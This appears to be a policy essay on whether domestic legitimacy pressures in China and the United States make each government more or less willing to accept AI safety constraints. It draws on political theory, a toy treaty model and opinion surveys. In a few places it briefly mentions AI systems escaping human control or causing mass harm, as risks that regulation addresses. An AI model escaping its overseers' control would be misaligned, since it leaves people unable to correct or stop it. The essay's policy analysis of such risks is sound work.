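# Whether domestic legitimacy pressures make states more or less willing to accept AI safety constraints

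## What legitimacy pressures and AI safety constraints are

Governments depend on the acceptance of the people they rule, and artificial intelligence (AI) can threaten that acceptance by displacing workers, causing accidents or spreading unwelcome content. Whether this threat makes governments more willing to restrict AI is an open question. It matters most for China and the United States, where the leading developers work. China's leaders base much of their claim to rule on stability and rising living standards, while American leaders answer to voters. If public discontent pushes both governments towards restraint, each has a domestic reason to accept limits that the other might also want. If it pushes them to deploy AI faster, any agreement between them has to overcome domestic politics as well as mutual distrust.

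Chinese policy on jobs suggests that legitimacy pressures could make a state either more or less willing to accept AI safety constraints. The government aims for 70 percent AI adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*. It wants the growth because the working-age population is shrinking, consumers spend little and a property crisis drags on. But officials also fear protests, strikes and online anger from people who lose their work, and Scanlon thinks this fear may slow adoption. So far adoption has continued. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) that it was above 80 percent in key industries by October 2026. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) forecasts a dilemma that no government has yet faced: a regime that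 depends on growth is in danger if growth fails, but if AI delivers the growth, the regime faces more redundant and disaffected citizens.

American politicians are also pulled in two directions. In the November 2026 midterms, President Donald Trump's Republican Party lost heavily in House, Senate and governors' races. In a survey of roughly 100,000 voters, about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Boak 2026, *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt*). This gives leaders strong reason to want the investment and growth that AI might bring. They also have reason to be careful, since Boak describes AI as a source of fear rather than hope in an economy that is still growing.

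### Legitimacy and its sources

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of "legitimacy". In the normative sense, a government is legitimate if its power is justified. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, it is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. The descriptive sense is more useful for explaining what governments do, because a leader who fears unrest worries about what people believe, whether or not the government's power is justified. *Legitimacy* here therefore means the belief among the governed that their government has the right to rule. Weber thought that order based on this belief was more stable than order based on self-interest or habit.

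People can consider a state legitimate for different reasons. The sociologist Zhao, in *Politics of Legitimacy* (2026), distinguishes between the values a state upholds, the procedures by which it chooses its leaders, and its capacity to provide public goods. *Performance legitimacy* falls into the last category because it rests on results such as growth, jobs and order rather than elections. Scanlon describes the Chinese version as a tacit bargain in which citizens accept single-party rule in exchange for better lives. Surveys provide some evidence for this. Truex, in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (2025), concludes from existing research that growth in a person's own income is a particularly important driver of support for the Chinese government, though he also thinks that Chinese respondents overstate their support.

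Some theorists doubt that a bargain of this kind counts as legitimacy at all. Tannenberg, Bernhard and colleagues (2020) note in *Claiming the right to rule* that for Weber legitimacy had to be more than obedience in return for material benefits. Support that people give in exchange for results can also disappear when the results do, so a government that relies on it has to worry more about the labour market than one that can count on deeper loyalty.

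*Electoral accountability* is the power of voters to remove leaders whose decisions they dislike. In the basic theory, as stated in Maloy's (2014) *Linkages of Electoral Accountability*, the threat of losing office influences what politicians do while they hold it. Scholars disagree about how strictly to define accountability. Under the strict definition in *Elections and accountability for the economy*, voters must re-elect incumbents who perform well and remove those who perform badly. Most scholars require only that performance affect vote shares. The looser standard is probably the realistic one for a politician weighing an AI bill, since the prospect of losing a few points in a close district is enough to cause worry.

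*Legitimacy pressure* is a leader's expectation that a policy will gain or lose public acceptance, expressed mainly through unrest in autocracies and votes in democracies. Leaders can respond to this expectation before a riot or a lost election. Expectations are hard to observe, and a government that acts early enough prevents the protest that would have been evidence of the pressure.

### A difference of degree

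Most governments justify their rule with a mix of claims, according to the best data on the subject. Tannenberg and colleagues asked country experts to rate how far governments in 183 countries, from 1900 to 2019, justified their rule by performance, ideology, the person of the leader and legal procedure. On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("almost exclusively"), the averages for all four claims fell between 2.00 and 2.15, with performance the highest. Democracies invoked performance more than closed autocracies did, meaning states without multiparty elections for the executive. These data do not fit the view that China relies on performance for its legitimacy and the United States on elections.

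That last category includes China, but its average is a poor guide to Beijing because it also includes absolute monarchies, which base little of their claim to rule on performance. The ratings also record what rulers claim, not what their subjects believe. Still, they show that results matter even where there are elections. The Party also does not rely on results alone. Gilley, a political scientist, and a co-author analysed 168 articles published in China on the regime's legitimacy and found that ideology remained a leading strategy for securing it in future.

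Chinese officials pay attention to public opinion even though they don't face a vote. Scanlon cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36 percent of queries, against 22 percent in the United States. Public opinion has also changed policy, which is a much bigger step than answering a query. In 2020 a magazine article described how algorithms endangered food delivery workers by dictating their routes and delivery times. Sheehan (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the large public outcry led regulators, within a year, to write protections for such workers into draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see.

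U.S. voters judge both results and procedure. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten midterm voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

Two differences remain. First, when American voters punish bad results, they replace the people in office and keep the constitution. In China the ruling party and the political system are so closely joined that anger at the party can threaten the system, so the leadership may react to smaller signs of trouble. Second, Chinese leaders can suppress discontent on a scale that American leaders cannot. Ong's *The CCP After the Zero-Covid Fail* observes that the Party responded with both concession and repression when people protested against strict Covid lockdowns in late 2022. Public anger about AI may therefore lead the Party to censor complaints and leave the technology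 unchanged.

### Five types of constraint

"AI safety" means different things in different places. In China before late 2022, it largely meant control over content, according to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Elsewhere it often means preventing disasters. Because a government can be strict about safety in one sense and lax in another, it helps to sort safety measures by what they restrain.

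A *content rule*, such as China's ban on using AI to generate fake news, limits what an AI system may say or show. A *user-protection rule* shields the people who use a service, such as children talking to chatbots. For example, Chinese users have had the right to switch off algorithmic recommendations since 2022.

A *disruption limit* slows deployment to limit its effects on jobs, traffic, electricity bills or local communities. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese government called for carefully managing the scope, pace and intensity of AI use in labour-intensive industries.

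A *frontier safety rule* requires developers of the most capable models to test for, report or prevent severe harm. California's rule requires companies to plan for the possibility that an AI system escapes human control or kills a large number of people. An *international commitment* is a promise to other states to limit, test or report on AI, whether or not it is legally binding. In November 2023, governments including China and the United States signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain. They promised to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI but did not commit to any particular limit.

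A state may accept one kind of AI constraint and refuse another. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, contrasts California's law, which deals with loss of control and mass deaths, with China's rules, which concentrate on information control and data protection. The trade-offs also differ. Content rules serve an aim the Party had long before chatbots existed. Limits on disruption give up some growth to calm people who can see exactly what they stand to lose. Frontier safety rules burden a country's most prized companies now to prevent a catastrophe that no voter has experienced, and an international commitment adds the worry that a rival will cheat. Evidence that public pressure produces strict chatbot censorship is therefore not evidence that it will produce tests for dangerous capabilities.

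Counting regulations is an unreliable way to measure safety constraints, because one document can contain several types of rule. The Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms combine instructions about content with rights for users and protections for delivery workers. Some provisions also have little force, so adopting a rule does not necessarily restrain anyone. The Carnegie Endowment considers many of the Chinese provisions too vague to enforce, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

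### Who makes the decisions

The Chinese Communist Party governs China and allows no rivals for power. Its leader, Xi Jinping, sets the general direction of AI policy, but Sheehan found that mid-level officials work out the details, while academics, journalists and company researchers press their views from outside. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issues formal government policy, such as the October 2026 guidelines on jobs.

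Two Chinese agencies that shape AI policy have different priorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China began as a regulator of online content and went on to draft the country's main rules on algorithms and generative AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, focuses on growth. Its influence on AI rose after the economy weakened in 2022, and it was listed second among the signatories of the 2023 rules on generative AI, after the Cyberspace Administration. The order of signatures is one measure of bureaucratic rank in China. Legitimacy pressure therefore reaches Chinese policy through at least two agencies, which are responsible for online order and prosperity respectively.

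In the United States, no single body decides whether to accept AI safety constraints. The president directs the federal agencies, can issue executive orders without a vote in Congress, and can veto bills. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, writes federal law. Voters elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years, so unpopular decisions can still hurt the president's party when the president cannot run again. The fifty state legislatures pass their own laws, including California's frontier safety rule. Congress can override such laws, which is called *pre-emption*. A constraint that wins votes for a politician in one of these bodies may reduce campaign money or growth for a politician in another, and "American willingness" to accept constraints often means the outcome of the contest between them.

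### The problem of inference

If China and the United States restricted AI to different degrees, a simple comparison of the two could not show why, because there are at least five possible causes. The two governments secure their legitimacy in different ways. Americans are much richer on average, and American courts protect speech that Chinese regulators forbid. Chinese developers work in a market that the state shields from major Western competitors, but they have had trouble getting advanced chips since Washington restricted exports in October 2022. Finally, a country that believes it is behind in a race has different reasons to regulate from one that believes it is ahead.

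Comparing a country with itself at different times rules out some of these rival explanations, because its constitution and legal tradition stay roughly the same while the pressure changes. The Carnegie Endowment's history allows such a comparison for China. From 2017 to early 2020, the Chinese government promoted AI with few rules. It then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, a period when annual growth reached 8.4 percent. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022 and youth unemployment hit 21.3 percent in June 2023, and in these years regulators softened their draft rules on generative AI. According to the history, Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel strong and relax it when they feel weak.

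The Party loosened its rules just when its results were worst, which seems to count against the idea that legitimacy pressure leads to restraint. But the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had also shown Chinese leaders that their companies were behind, and either the poor results or the lag in AI could explain the change. The earliest period suggests that China's position in the AI race mattered more, because growth was healthy, at about 6.5 percent, and the government still regulated little, although the technology was also young and there was less to regulate. Only since early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier, has China had strong AI companies and a weak economy at the same time, so what Beijing has done since then is better evidence about which factor matters more than anything it did before.

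The rules that regulators softened in 2023 dealt largely with content. The guidelines of October 2026, also issued when youth unemployment was high, call for more caution about jobs. Economic weakness may therefore loosen constraints on content and tighten those on jobs, although guidelines are milder than binding rules.

Sheehan's method comes closer to identifying causes. He starts with the text of a finished regulation and traces each provision back to the people and events that produced it. This allowed him to attribute the protections for delivery workers to a public outcry and the content provisions to the Party's own concerns. Comparing American states offers another check, since their legislators face different voters under the same federal constitution. Studying other countries can separate the effects of a political system from the effects of leading in AI, which coincide in China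 and the United States. Vietnam has one-party rule but no leading AI industry, and most democracies have competitive elections but are not AI leaders.

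## What political theory predicts

Political scientists have long studied why governments hold back new technologies and when they can reach agreements with rivals. Most of their theories are older than modern AI, so the predictions below extend arguments first made about railways, trade talks and military crises. The theories differ on whether an insecure government slows technology down. Several also imply that restraint at home and agreement abroad have different causes.

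### Rulers who fear replacement

Some nineteenth-century rulers opposed factories and railways that would have made their countries richer. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that these rulers feared new technology would threaten their hold on power. It can enrich a ruler's rivals or create new groups that can rebel, and a ruler may give up growth to avoid that. The tsars resisted industry until Russia lost the Crimean War. Industrialisation then brought turmoil in the cities and, in 1905, a revolution.

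In the model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α, and citizens then decide whether to keep the ruler. Citizens like growth, so adoption wins support, but it also unsettles politics and makes the ruler easier to remove. The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ after adopting the technology and γμ after refusing it. The ruler survives with probability 0.5 + μ after adopting and 0.5 + γμ − (α − 1) after refusing, with both probabilities limited to between 0 and 1. The term α − 1 is the growth that citizens miss out on, which lowers the ruler's chance of survival after refusing.

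Because tax revenue rises with output, the ruler adopts the technology when α times the chance of survival with it is at least as large as the chance of survival without it. Between the extremes, the ruler blocks the technology when γ exceeds α + 1.5(α − 1)/μ.

Suppose, for illustration, that the technology raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and refusing it doubles the ruler's advantage (γ = 2). A weak ruler with μ = 0.05 compares 0.605 for adopting with 0.50 for refusing, and adopts, because citizens would probably remove a ruler who denied them growth. A ruler with μ = 0.5 cannot lose power either way and adopts for the revenue. But a ruler with μ = 0.2 compares 0.77 with 0.80 and blocks the technology. Rulers therefore block the technology when they are strong enough to survive without growth but could still lose power if they allowed change. Acemoglu and Robinson place Russia and Austria-Hungary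 in this middle range, the nineteenth-century United States at the competitive end, and the British and German aristocracies at the secure end, though they call such readings speculative.

The prediction for China depends on how secure its leaders feel. The Party should deploy AI freely if it is as safe as the British aristocracy was, but hold back the uses that threaten it if it fears for its position. American politicians face strong competition, so they should mostly favour adoption. The theory also predicts more blocking where rulers have more to lose by leaving office, and Chinese leaders would lose far more by falling from power than an American president does by retiring.

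The model also helps predict which uses of AI a nervous government would restrict. In the model, rulers care about losing power, and about economic losses only if those lead to a loss of power. British landowners accepted industry, although it reduced the value of their land, because they kept political control. By this logic, unemployed clerks worry Beijing only to the extent that they might organise, while a chatbot that spreads criticism of the Party worries it immediately. The theory therefore fits strict content rules, and limits on economic disruption where unrest is plausible. It gives less reason to expect frontier safety rules. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger any ruler, but that danger would influence leaders only if they believed in it.

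The model assumes that adopting a technology costs nothing and always makes society better off, so blocking it is always a mistake. This limits what we can learn from it about safety, because it leaves out technologies that might cause a disaster and governments that restrain them for good reason.

### Whose support a leader needs

Selectorate theory, set out by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), starts from how many people a leader has to keep satisfied. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader with a small coalition can keep its members loyal with private rewards such as posts and contracts. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, mentions this argument as one explanation of how autocrats discourage insiders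 from plotting against them. A leader with a coalition of millions cannot reward each member individually and has to offer public goods, which benefit everyone.

Preventing an AI catastrophe is a public good, so selectorate theory suggests that American leaders would do more to prevent one than Chinese leaders. The Chinese winning coalition, senior figures in the Party, the army and the state, might prefer contracts for favoured AI companies. But growth also benefits the whole public, and the theory doesn't specify how a leader with a large coalition would trade growth against safety. The theory also implies that autocrats have little reason to care about people outside the coalition, but experiments on Chinese officials suggest that these officials do care.

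For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted requests on the websites of 2,103 Chinese county governments. Each request appeared to come from a citizen seeking help to obtain the Minimum Livelihood Guarantee, a cash payment for poor residents. The researchers randomly chose some requests to include a vague threat of collective action, others a threat to complain to higher levels of government, and others a claim to be a loyal, long-standing Party member.

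China Data Lab's *Exploring Why Authoritarian Regimes Are Responsive to Ordinary Citizens* reports that counties answered 23 percent of plain requests, 31 percent of those that threatened collective action and 30 percent of those that threatened a complaint to superiors. The study's estimates of the effect are slightly larger than these raw differences, at 8 to 10 percentage points for each threat. The threat of collective action also made officials more likely to reply publicly. Party loyalty had no reliable effect. This fits poorly with the idea that autocrats look after insiders first, although an ordinary party member is far outside the winning coalition.

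Local unrest is associated with better constituency service even when nobody makes a threat. Distelhorst and Hou (2017), in *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, sent 1,225 appeals to Chinese mayors' offices in 2012 and 2013, in the names of jobless people, migrant workers, entrepreneurs and recent graduates. The offices gave helpful answers to 43 percent, a higher rate than several earlier studies had found for elected representatives in democracies. Service was better in cities with more social unrest and in cities with economies dominated by industry and services. Traditional measures of state capacity did not predict the quality of service.

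Distelhorst and Hou think officials want to learn where policies are failing, as well as to prevent the next protest. Letters give the government that information, and people stop writing if nobody answers. On this account, a government without elections has a lasting reason to listen to complaints about AI, including from people who pose no immediate threat. However, the association with unrest is only a correlation, whereas Chen and colleagues assigned their threats at random.

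These results apply most directly to disruption limits. Drivers or couriers who lose work to machines know they have been affected, often live in the same city, and can credibly threaten to gather outside a government office. People who worry about a future catastrophe are scattered and have no specific grievance to bring to a county official.

Local officials who answer questions about welfare may not be as responsive to demands for AI constraints. Answering a question takes an official a few minutes, while restricting a profitable technology costs a city investment and tax revenue. The threat to complain to superiors also works only because local officials want to look good to them. Where superiors judge local officials by how fast they adopt AI, officials with the same ambition would speed up deployment.

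### AI that strengthens the government

Some AI strengthens those in power, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson assume that new technology weakens them. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, examines facial recognition in China using records of local unrest and government purchases. After unrest, local governments bought more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then innovated more for both the state and commercial customers.

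In the blocking model, facial recognition has a γ below 1 because the technology makes the ruler safer. Such a ruler has no reason to block it at any level of insecurity, and fear of unrest becomes a reason to buy more AI. Facial recognition could also weaken the case for disruption limits, since a government that can detect and break up protests early has less to fear from displaced workers. But the finding does not apply to all AI. Unlike a camera system that reports to the police, a chatbot may give millions of people information that the authorities don't want them to have, so the same government can easily promote cameras and restrict chatbots.

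Foreign rivalry is another reason for an insecure government to move fast. Acemoglu and Robinson extend their model by adding a more advanced country that may invade, and the invasion is less likely to succeed the more the defender produces. The ruler above blocked the technology because adopting it was worth only 0.77, compared with 0.80 for refusing. If the threat is serious enough that adopting the technology raises the chance of escaping conquest by 10 percent, the value of adopting rises to about 0.85 relative to 0.80 for refusing, and the ruler adopts it. The historical examples are Russia after the Crimean War and Japan after it came under pressure from the United States and the European powers.

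The argument is more plausible in a milder form, because neither Washington nor Beijing expects the other to invade if it builds better chatbots. People judge their government partly by national strength, so leaders can present a lead in AI as proof of competence and may fear that a lag will look like humiliation. Speed then becomes a source of legitimacy in itself. A frontier safety rule that seems to help the rival could lose a president votes or damage the Party's claim to have made China strong, even among people who do not much like AI. Fear of falling behind may partly explain why Beijing softened its rules on generative AI in 2023.

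The argument depends on leaders believing that faster deployment makes their country stronger. If they thought that advanced systems might escape their control or cause a disaster at home, rivalry would no longer be such a clear reason to deploy quickly.

### Bargaining at two tables

A government that wants international limits on AI still has to get them accepted at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables at once, one with foreign governments and one with domestic groups. He calls the set of agreements a government could get accepted at home its *win-set*. A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

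Putnam counts any decision needed to endorse an agreement or carry it out as domestic acceptance, whether a legislature, a ministry, a trade union or an army makes it. This does not require a vote, so China's leaders also have to negotiate at home, where the economic planners and the internet regulator might want different things.

Domestic groups compare a proposed deal with having no deal, not with the best deal they can imagine. Putnam infers that the less they would lose without an agreement, the smaller the win-set, meaning the range of agreements they would approve. Public anger over job losses could make having no AI treaty look worse and so enlarge the win-set. But if the government calms that anger with its own limits on disruption, the treaty offers less, and the win-set may shrink again.

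Institutions also affect what a leader can accept. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. American negotiators can use this to extract concessions, but their partners have to worry about what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise in good faith and cannot deliver it. A dictatorship that is well insulated from domestic pressure has a larger win-set, meaning it can agree to more, but it has a harder time claiming that its people would never allow a concession. If legitimacy pressure narrows what Beijing can accept, China may become a tougher negotiator without becoming more willing to accept constraints.

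Publicity often makes compromise harder. Putnam observes that politicising an issue tends to draw in people who are less worried about the talks failing, as he thinks happened in the Panama Canal negotiations. Growing public interest in AI could therefore increase demand for safety but also make a deal with a rival harder to reach.

Domestic division can, however, make an agreement easier to reach. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, A and B. Of the voters, 45 percent would accept only A, 45 percent would accept only B, and 10 percent would accept either. Either agreement would then win 55 percent of the vote against no deal. If 90 percent would accept only A, B could not pass. A country split over what to do about AI may therefore be able to accept more kinds of agreement than a united one.

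Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and President Jimmy Carter promised to end price controls on American oil. In each country, a faction in the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it through. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, appeared reluctant in public but privately favoured the stimulus. Putnam concludes that domestic support was necessary but would probably not have been enough without foreign pressure.

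Something similar could happen with AI if officials in both countries who want limits are losing the domestic argument to people who say the rival will not limit itself. A promise from the other side would remove their opponents' best objection. The precedent is only moderately encouraging, because the countries at Bonn were allies. Putnam expects messages from abroad to change fewer minds when relations are distant or the subject is military, and many people in both capitals see AI as a military technology.

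### Whether the other side believes a promise

An agreement on AI would require each government to believe what the other says about systems it cannot easily inspect. The theory of audience costs describes how domestic politics can make a leader's words more believable. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. The domestic audience punishes a leader who backs down, and the punishment grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Bluffing is therefore riskier for a leader with a strong domestic audience, so foreigners can take that leader's threats more seriously. Fearon expected democracies to have this advantage.

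Weeks argues that many autocrats also face a domestic audience that can punish them for backing down. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, and most of them kept their jobs. In her account, some group must be able to coordinate to punish the leader, the group must dislike seeing the leader back down, and foreigners must be able to see the danger the leader is in. Elections are only one way to meet these conditions.

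She tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by checking how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action of its own. Less resistance suggests a more credible threat. With other factors held constant, the estimated probability of resistance was about 0.27 when the challenger was a stable democracy or a single-party regime. It was 0.48 for personalist regimes, in which one leader controls the security services and appointments. The overall pattern held when she left out countries with many disputes, including China.

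China is a single-party state, which suggests that a Chinese leader's public commitments should be about as credible as an American president's. But Xi Jinping has concentrated more power than his recent predecessors did. If other senior figures could no longer remove him, China would count as a personalist regime, and its commitments would be harder to believe.

These findings concern threats, whereas AI agreements consist of promises. Weeks leaves the credibility of treaty promises to further research, and it could differ greatly from the credibility of threats. People who condemn a leader for backing down from a threat may applaud the same leader for breaking a promise to a rival. They may also never learn that the promise was broken, because a company can train a forbidden model in a data centre without anyone outside noticing. Even for threats, the evidence is mixed. Research on crises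 since 1945 has found hardly any clear cases of the mechanism, partly because leaders avoid unambiguous threats and the public cares more about the substance of policy than about consistency.

Audience costs can also directly discourage restraint. A leader who has publicly promised to win the AI race would have to back down from that promise to accept a limit. The stronger the domestic audience, the more backing down would damage the leader politically.

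### An illustration of domestic pressure and treaties

A simple example with invented numbers shows how pressure that slows AI at home can make a treaty less attractive. Two states, A and B, each choose a deployment speed *s* between 0 and 1. The payoff to state *i*, when the other state is *j*, is:

0.6*sᵢ* + 0.8*sᵢsⱼ* − *cᵢsᵢ*² − *sⱼ*

The first term is the growth a state gets from its own AI. The second makes speed more valuable when the rival is also fast, as in a race. The third is the domestic harm from disruption, which legitimacy pressure raises by increasing *c*. The last is the harm a state suffers from the rival's deployment, such as lost security. Each state's best reply to the other is (0.6 + 0.8*sⱼ*)/(2*cᵢ*).

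Now suppose that the two states can sign a treaty that caps both speeds at 0.30.

| Disruption cost *c* | Speeds without a treaty (A, B) | Speeds with the ceiling (A, B) | Gain from the treaty (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in both | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.112, 0.112 |
| 1 in A, 1.5 in B | 0.43, 0.31 | 0.30, 0.28 | 0.010, 0.096 |
| 1.5 in both | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.27 | 0, 0 |

When neither state is under much pressure, both deploy faster than is good for them jointly, and the treaty helps both. When pressure rises in B alone, B slows down on its own, and A also slows, though by less, because the race is less intense. A would sign the treaty mainly to make B slower, but B is already close to the treaty's ceiling. A would have to cut its own speed from 0.43 to 0.30, while B would cut its speed by only 0.03. If negotiating takes 0.05 in effort and political capital from each government,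 A will now refuse a deal it would have accepted before.

A would also be a less reliable partner. When disruption costs are low in both states, a state that breaks the ceiling while the other keeps to it gains 0.014 once and risks losing a benefit of 0.112 in every later period. When only B faces pressure, A could gain about 0.013 by cheating, more than the 0.010 it gets each period from the treaty.

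Even without a treaty, the pressure lowers the sum of the two speeds from 1.00 to 0.74 when only B is under pressure and to 0.55 when both are, so it isn't bad for safety. In the last case the two governments could easily sign the agreement, because they wouldn't have to change anything to comply. A tighter ceiling of 0.20 would restore some of the agreement's value, with a gain of 0.053 for each government, but the same ceiling would have gained each of them 0.162 before the pressure rose.

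The result depends heavily on what people are upset about. Here they object to disruption caused by AI in their own country, which their government can reduce by itself. They might instead fear the other country's AI, perhaps because a dangerous system could spread across borders. If the weight on the rival's speed rises from 1 to 1.5 and *c* stays at 1 in both states, both still deploy at 0.50, since neither can protect itself by slowing down alone. But each now gains 0.212 from the ceiling, almost twice as much as before. Fear of catastrophe should therefore give governments more reason to accept a treaty than fear of unemployment does.

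Pressure for growth also makes the treaty more valuable, but the governments that need it most are also the most tempted to break it. If the benefit from a state's own deployment rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in both countries, they race at 0.67 and each gains 0.144 from the ceiling, while the reward for cheating more than triples, to 0.048.

If mistrust is the main obstacle, domestic pressure can help. A state with *c* = 1.5 prefers a speed of 0.28 when its rival deploys at 0.30, so it has no reason to exceed the ceiling even in secret. A rival that can see the protests has some reason to believe its promise. The pressured state could also offer a concession on another issue. When only B is under pressure, a concession to A worth 0.043 would leave each side with a gain of just over 0.05, enough to make negotiating worthwhile.

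The example also assumes that a government under pressure is free to slow down alone. Suppose B's leaders want to slow down, but domestic opponents point to the rival and keep the country at 0.50. B then bears the higher cost of disruption and cannot reduce it alone, so a ceiling that binds both states is worth 0.192 to B and still 0.112 to A. This resembles the situation at Bonn, where leaders used a foreign commitment to do what they could not have done on their own. In this case, domestic pressure makes a treaty more likely because it has failed to change policy at home.

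## What opinion surveys show in China, the United States and elsewhere

Public anger can push a government to restrain AI only where people are unhappy about it, and surveys record far more unhappiness in the United States than in China. For Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the public relations firm polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By this measure 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 67 percent in Brazil, 39 percent in Germany, 36 percent in Britain and 32 percent in the United States. The same poll shows how far apart Chinese and American respondents were on other questions:

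| Percentage of respondents who | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| trust AI | 87 | 32 |
| embrace its growing use | 54 | 17 |
| reject its growing use | 10 | 49 |
| expect generative AI to leave people like them behind | 26 | 54 |
| expect it to improve most people's work lives | 71 | 40 |
| think business leaders are honest about AI job cuts | 61 | 30 |

A third of the Chinese sample neither embraced nor rejected the spread of AI, so trust in AI does not necessarily mean enthusiasm for it. A later poll by Ipsos (2026), a market research company, suggests that Chinese trust is even more qualified. In that poll, 83 percent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI, but 79 percent said that they did not always trust AI tools and used them anyway. Both results can be right if people trust the technology as a whole but have doubts about the answers it gives them.

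Fear of being left behind is lower in China than in the United States at every income level. In Edelman's poll, 36 percent of the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents expected to be left behind, compared with 47 percent of the richest quarter of Americans. Within China, the fear was less common among the rich, with only 21 percent of the richest quarter expecting to be left behind. Attitudes also varied by occupation. Averaged over the five countries, 55 percent of technology workers embraced AI at work and 15 percent rejected it, while only 20 percent of transport workers embraced it and 35 percent rejected it. Some of the samples behind these industry averages were small.

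### How reliable the Chinese answers are

Chinese respondents have reasons to hide what they think. *Preference falsification* means stating an opinion one does not hold, in public or to a pollster, and researchers try to measure it with list experiments. One group of people sees a short list of harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Communist Party. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 percent of people support the Party, although nobody has said which statements they agree with.

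*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) reports four list experiments from an online survey in China. Measured support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher with direct questions than with the list method. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that support for the Party was above 90 percent with direct questions but between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments. List experiments can understate support, because some people lose count when a list gets longer.

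Even after a large correction, Chinese people would still trust AI more than Americans do. Subtracting 26.5 points from Edelman's figure for China gives about 60 percent, nearly twice the American level, and subtracting 40 points gives 47 percent. The true correction is probably smaller, because admitting distrust of AI is much less dangerous in China than admitting distrust of the Party. However, the government's heavy promotion of AI may make some respondents feel they are expected to sound enthusiastic.

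Preference falsification, in which respondents hide their real views, is a bigger problem for questions about the government's handling of AI. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about generative AI, but did not ask this in China.

Sampling is another source of error. Edelman set quotas for age, gender and region in China, but not for income or for rural and urban residence. Its stated margin of error of 3.1 points covers only random sampling error. Having too many young people in the sample would not explain the high trust, because trust was 88 percent among Chinese respondents under 35 and 86 percent among those aged 55 and over. Having too few poor people could matter more. The poll's "poorest quarter" is the poorest quarter of its respondents, and an online panel may include few migrant labourers or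 villagers. Robinson and Tannenberg also found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban and younger respondents, whom online panels reach most easily.

The Chinese figure also varies more between surveys than real opinion probably does. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), based on the firm's main annual survey, put Chinese trust in AI at 72 percent. The October poll put it at 87 percent, which Edelman reported as a rise of 9 points since November 2023, implying 78 percent then. American trust stayed between 30 and 32 percent across the same three surveys. Differences of 10 or 15 points between Chinese polls are therefore weak evidence of a change in opinion, but method alone is unlikely to explain a 55-point difference between China and the United States.

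People who mostly read favourable news about AI in state media may sincerely trust the technology rather than be hiding their fears. In Edelman's poll, 84 percent of Chinese respondents trusted technology journalists to tell the truth about generative AI, compared with 40 percent of Americans. Why people report high trust in AI matters to a government worried about its legitimacy. If they are hiding their fears, discontent may surface suddenly once a few speak out. The government is safer if favourable coverage has convinced them, at least until their own experience of AI contradicts what they have read.

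### American worries about AI

In the United States, concern about AI is high and growing slowly. Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. A year earlier the figures were 50, 10 and 38 percent. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern is rising in that age group.

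Opinion about jobs has moved further. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026). In both years, only 5 percent expected more jobs. This worry could support limits on disruption, and it was widespread before most people had lost any work to AI.

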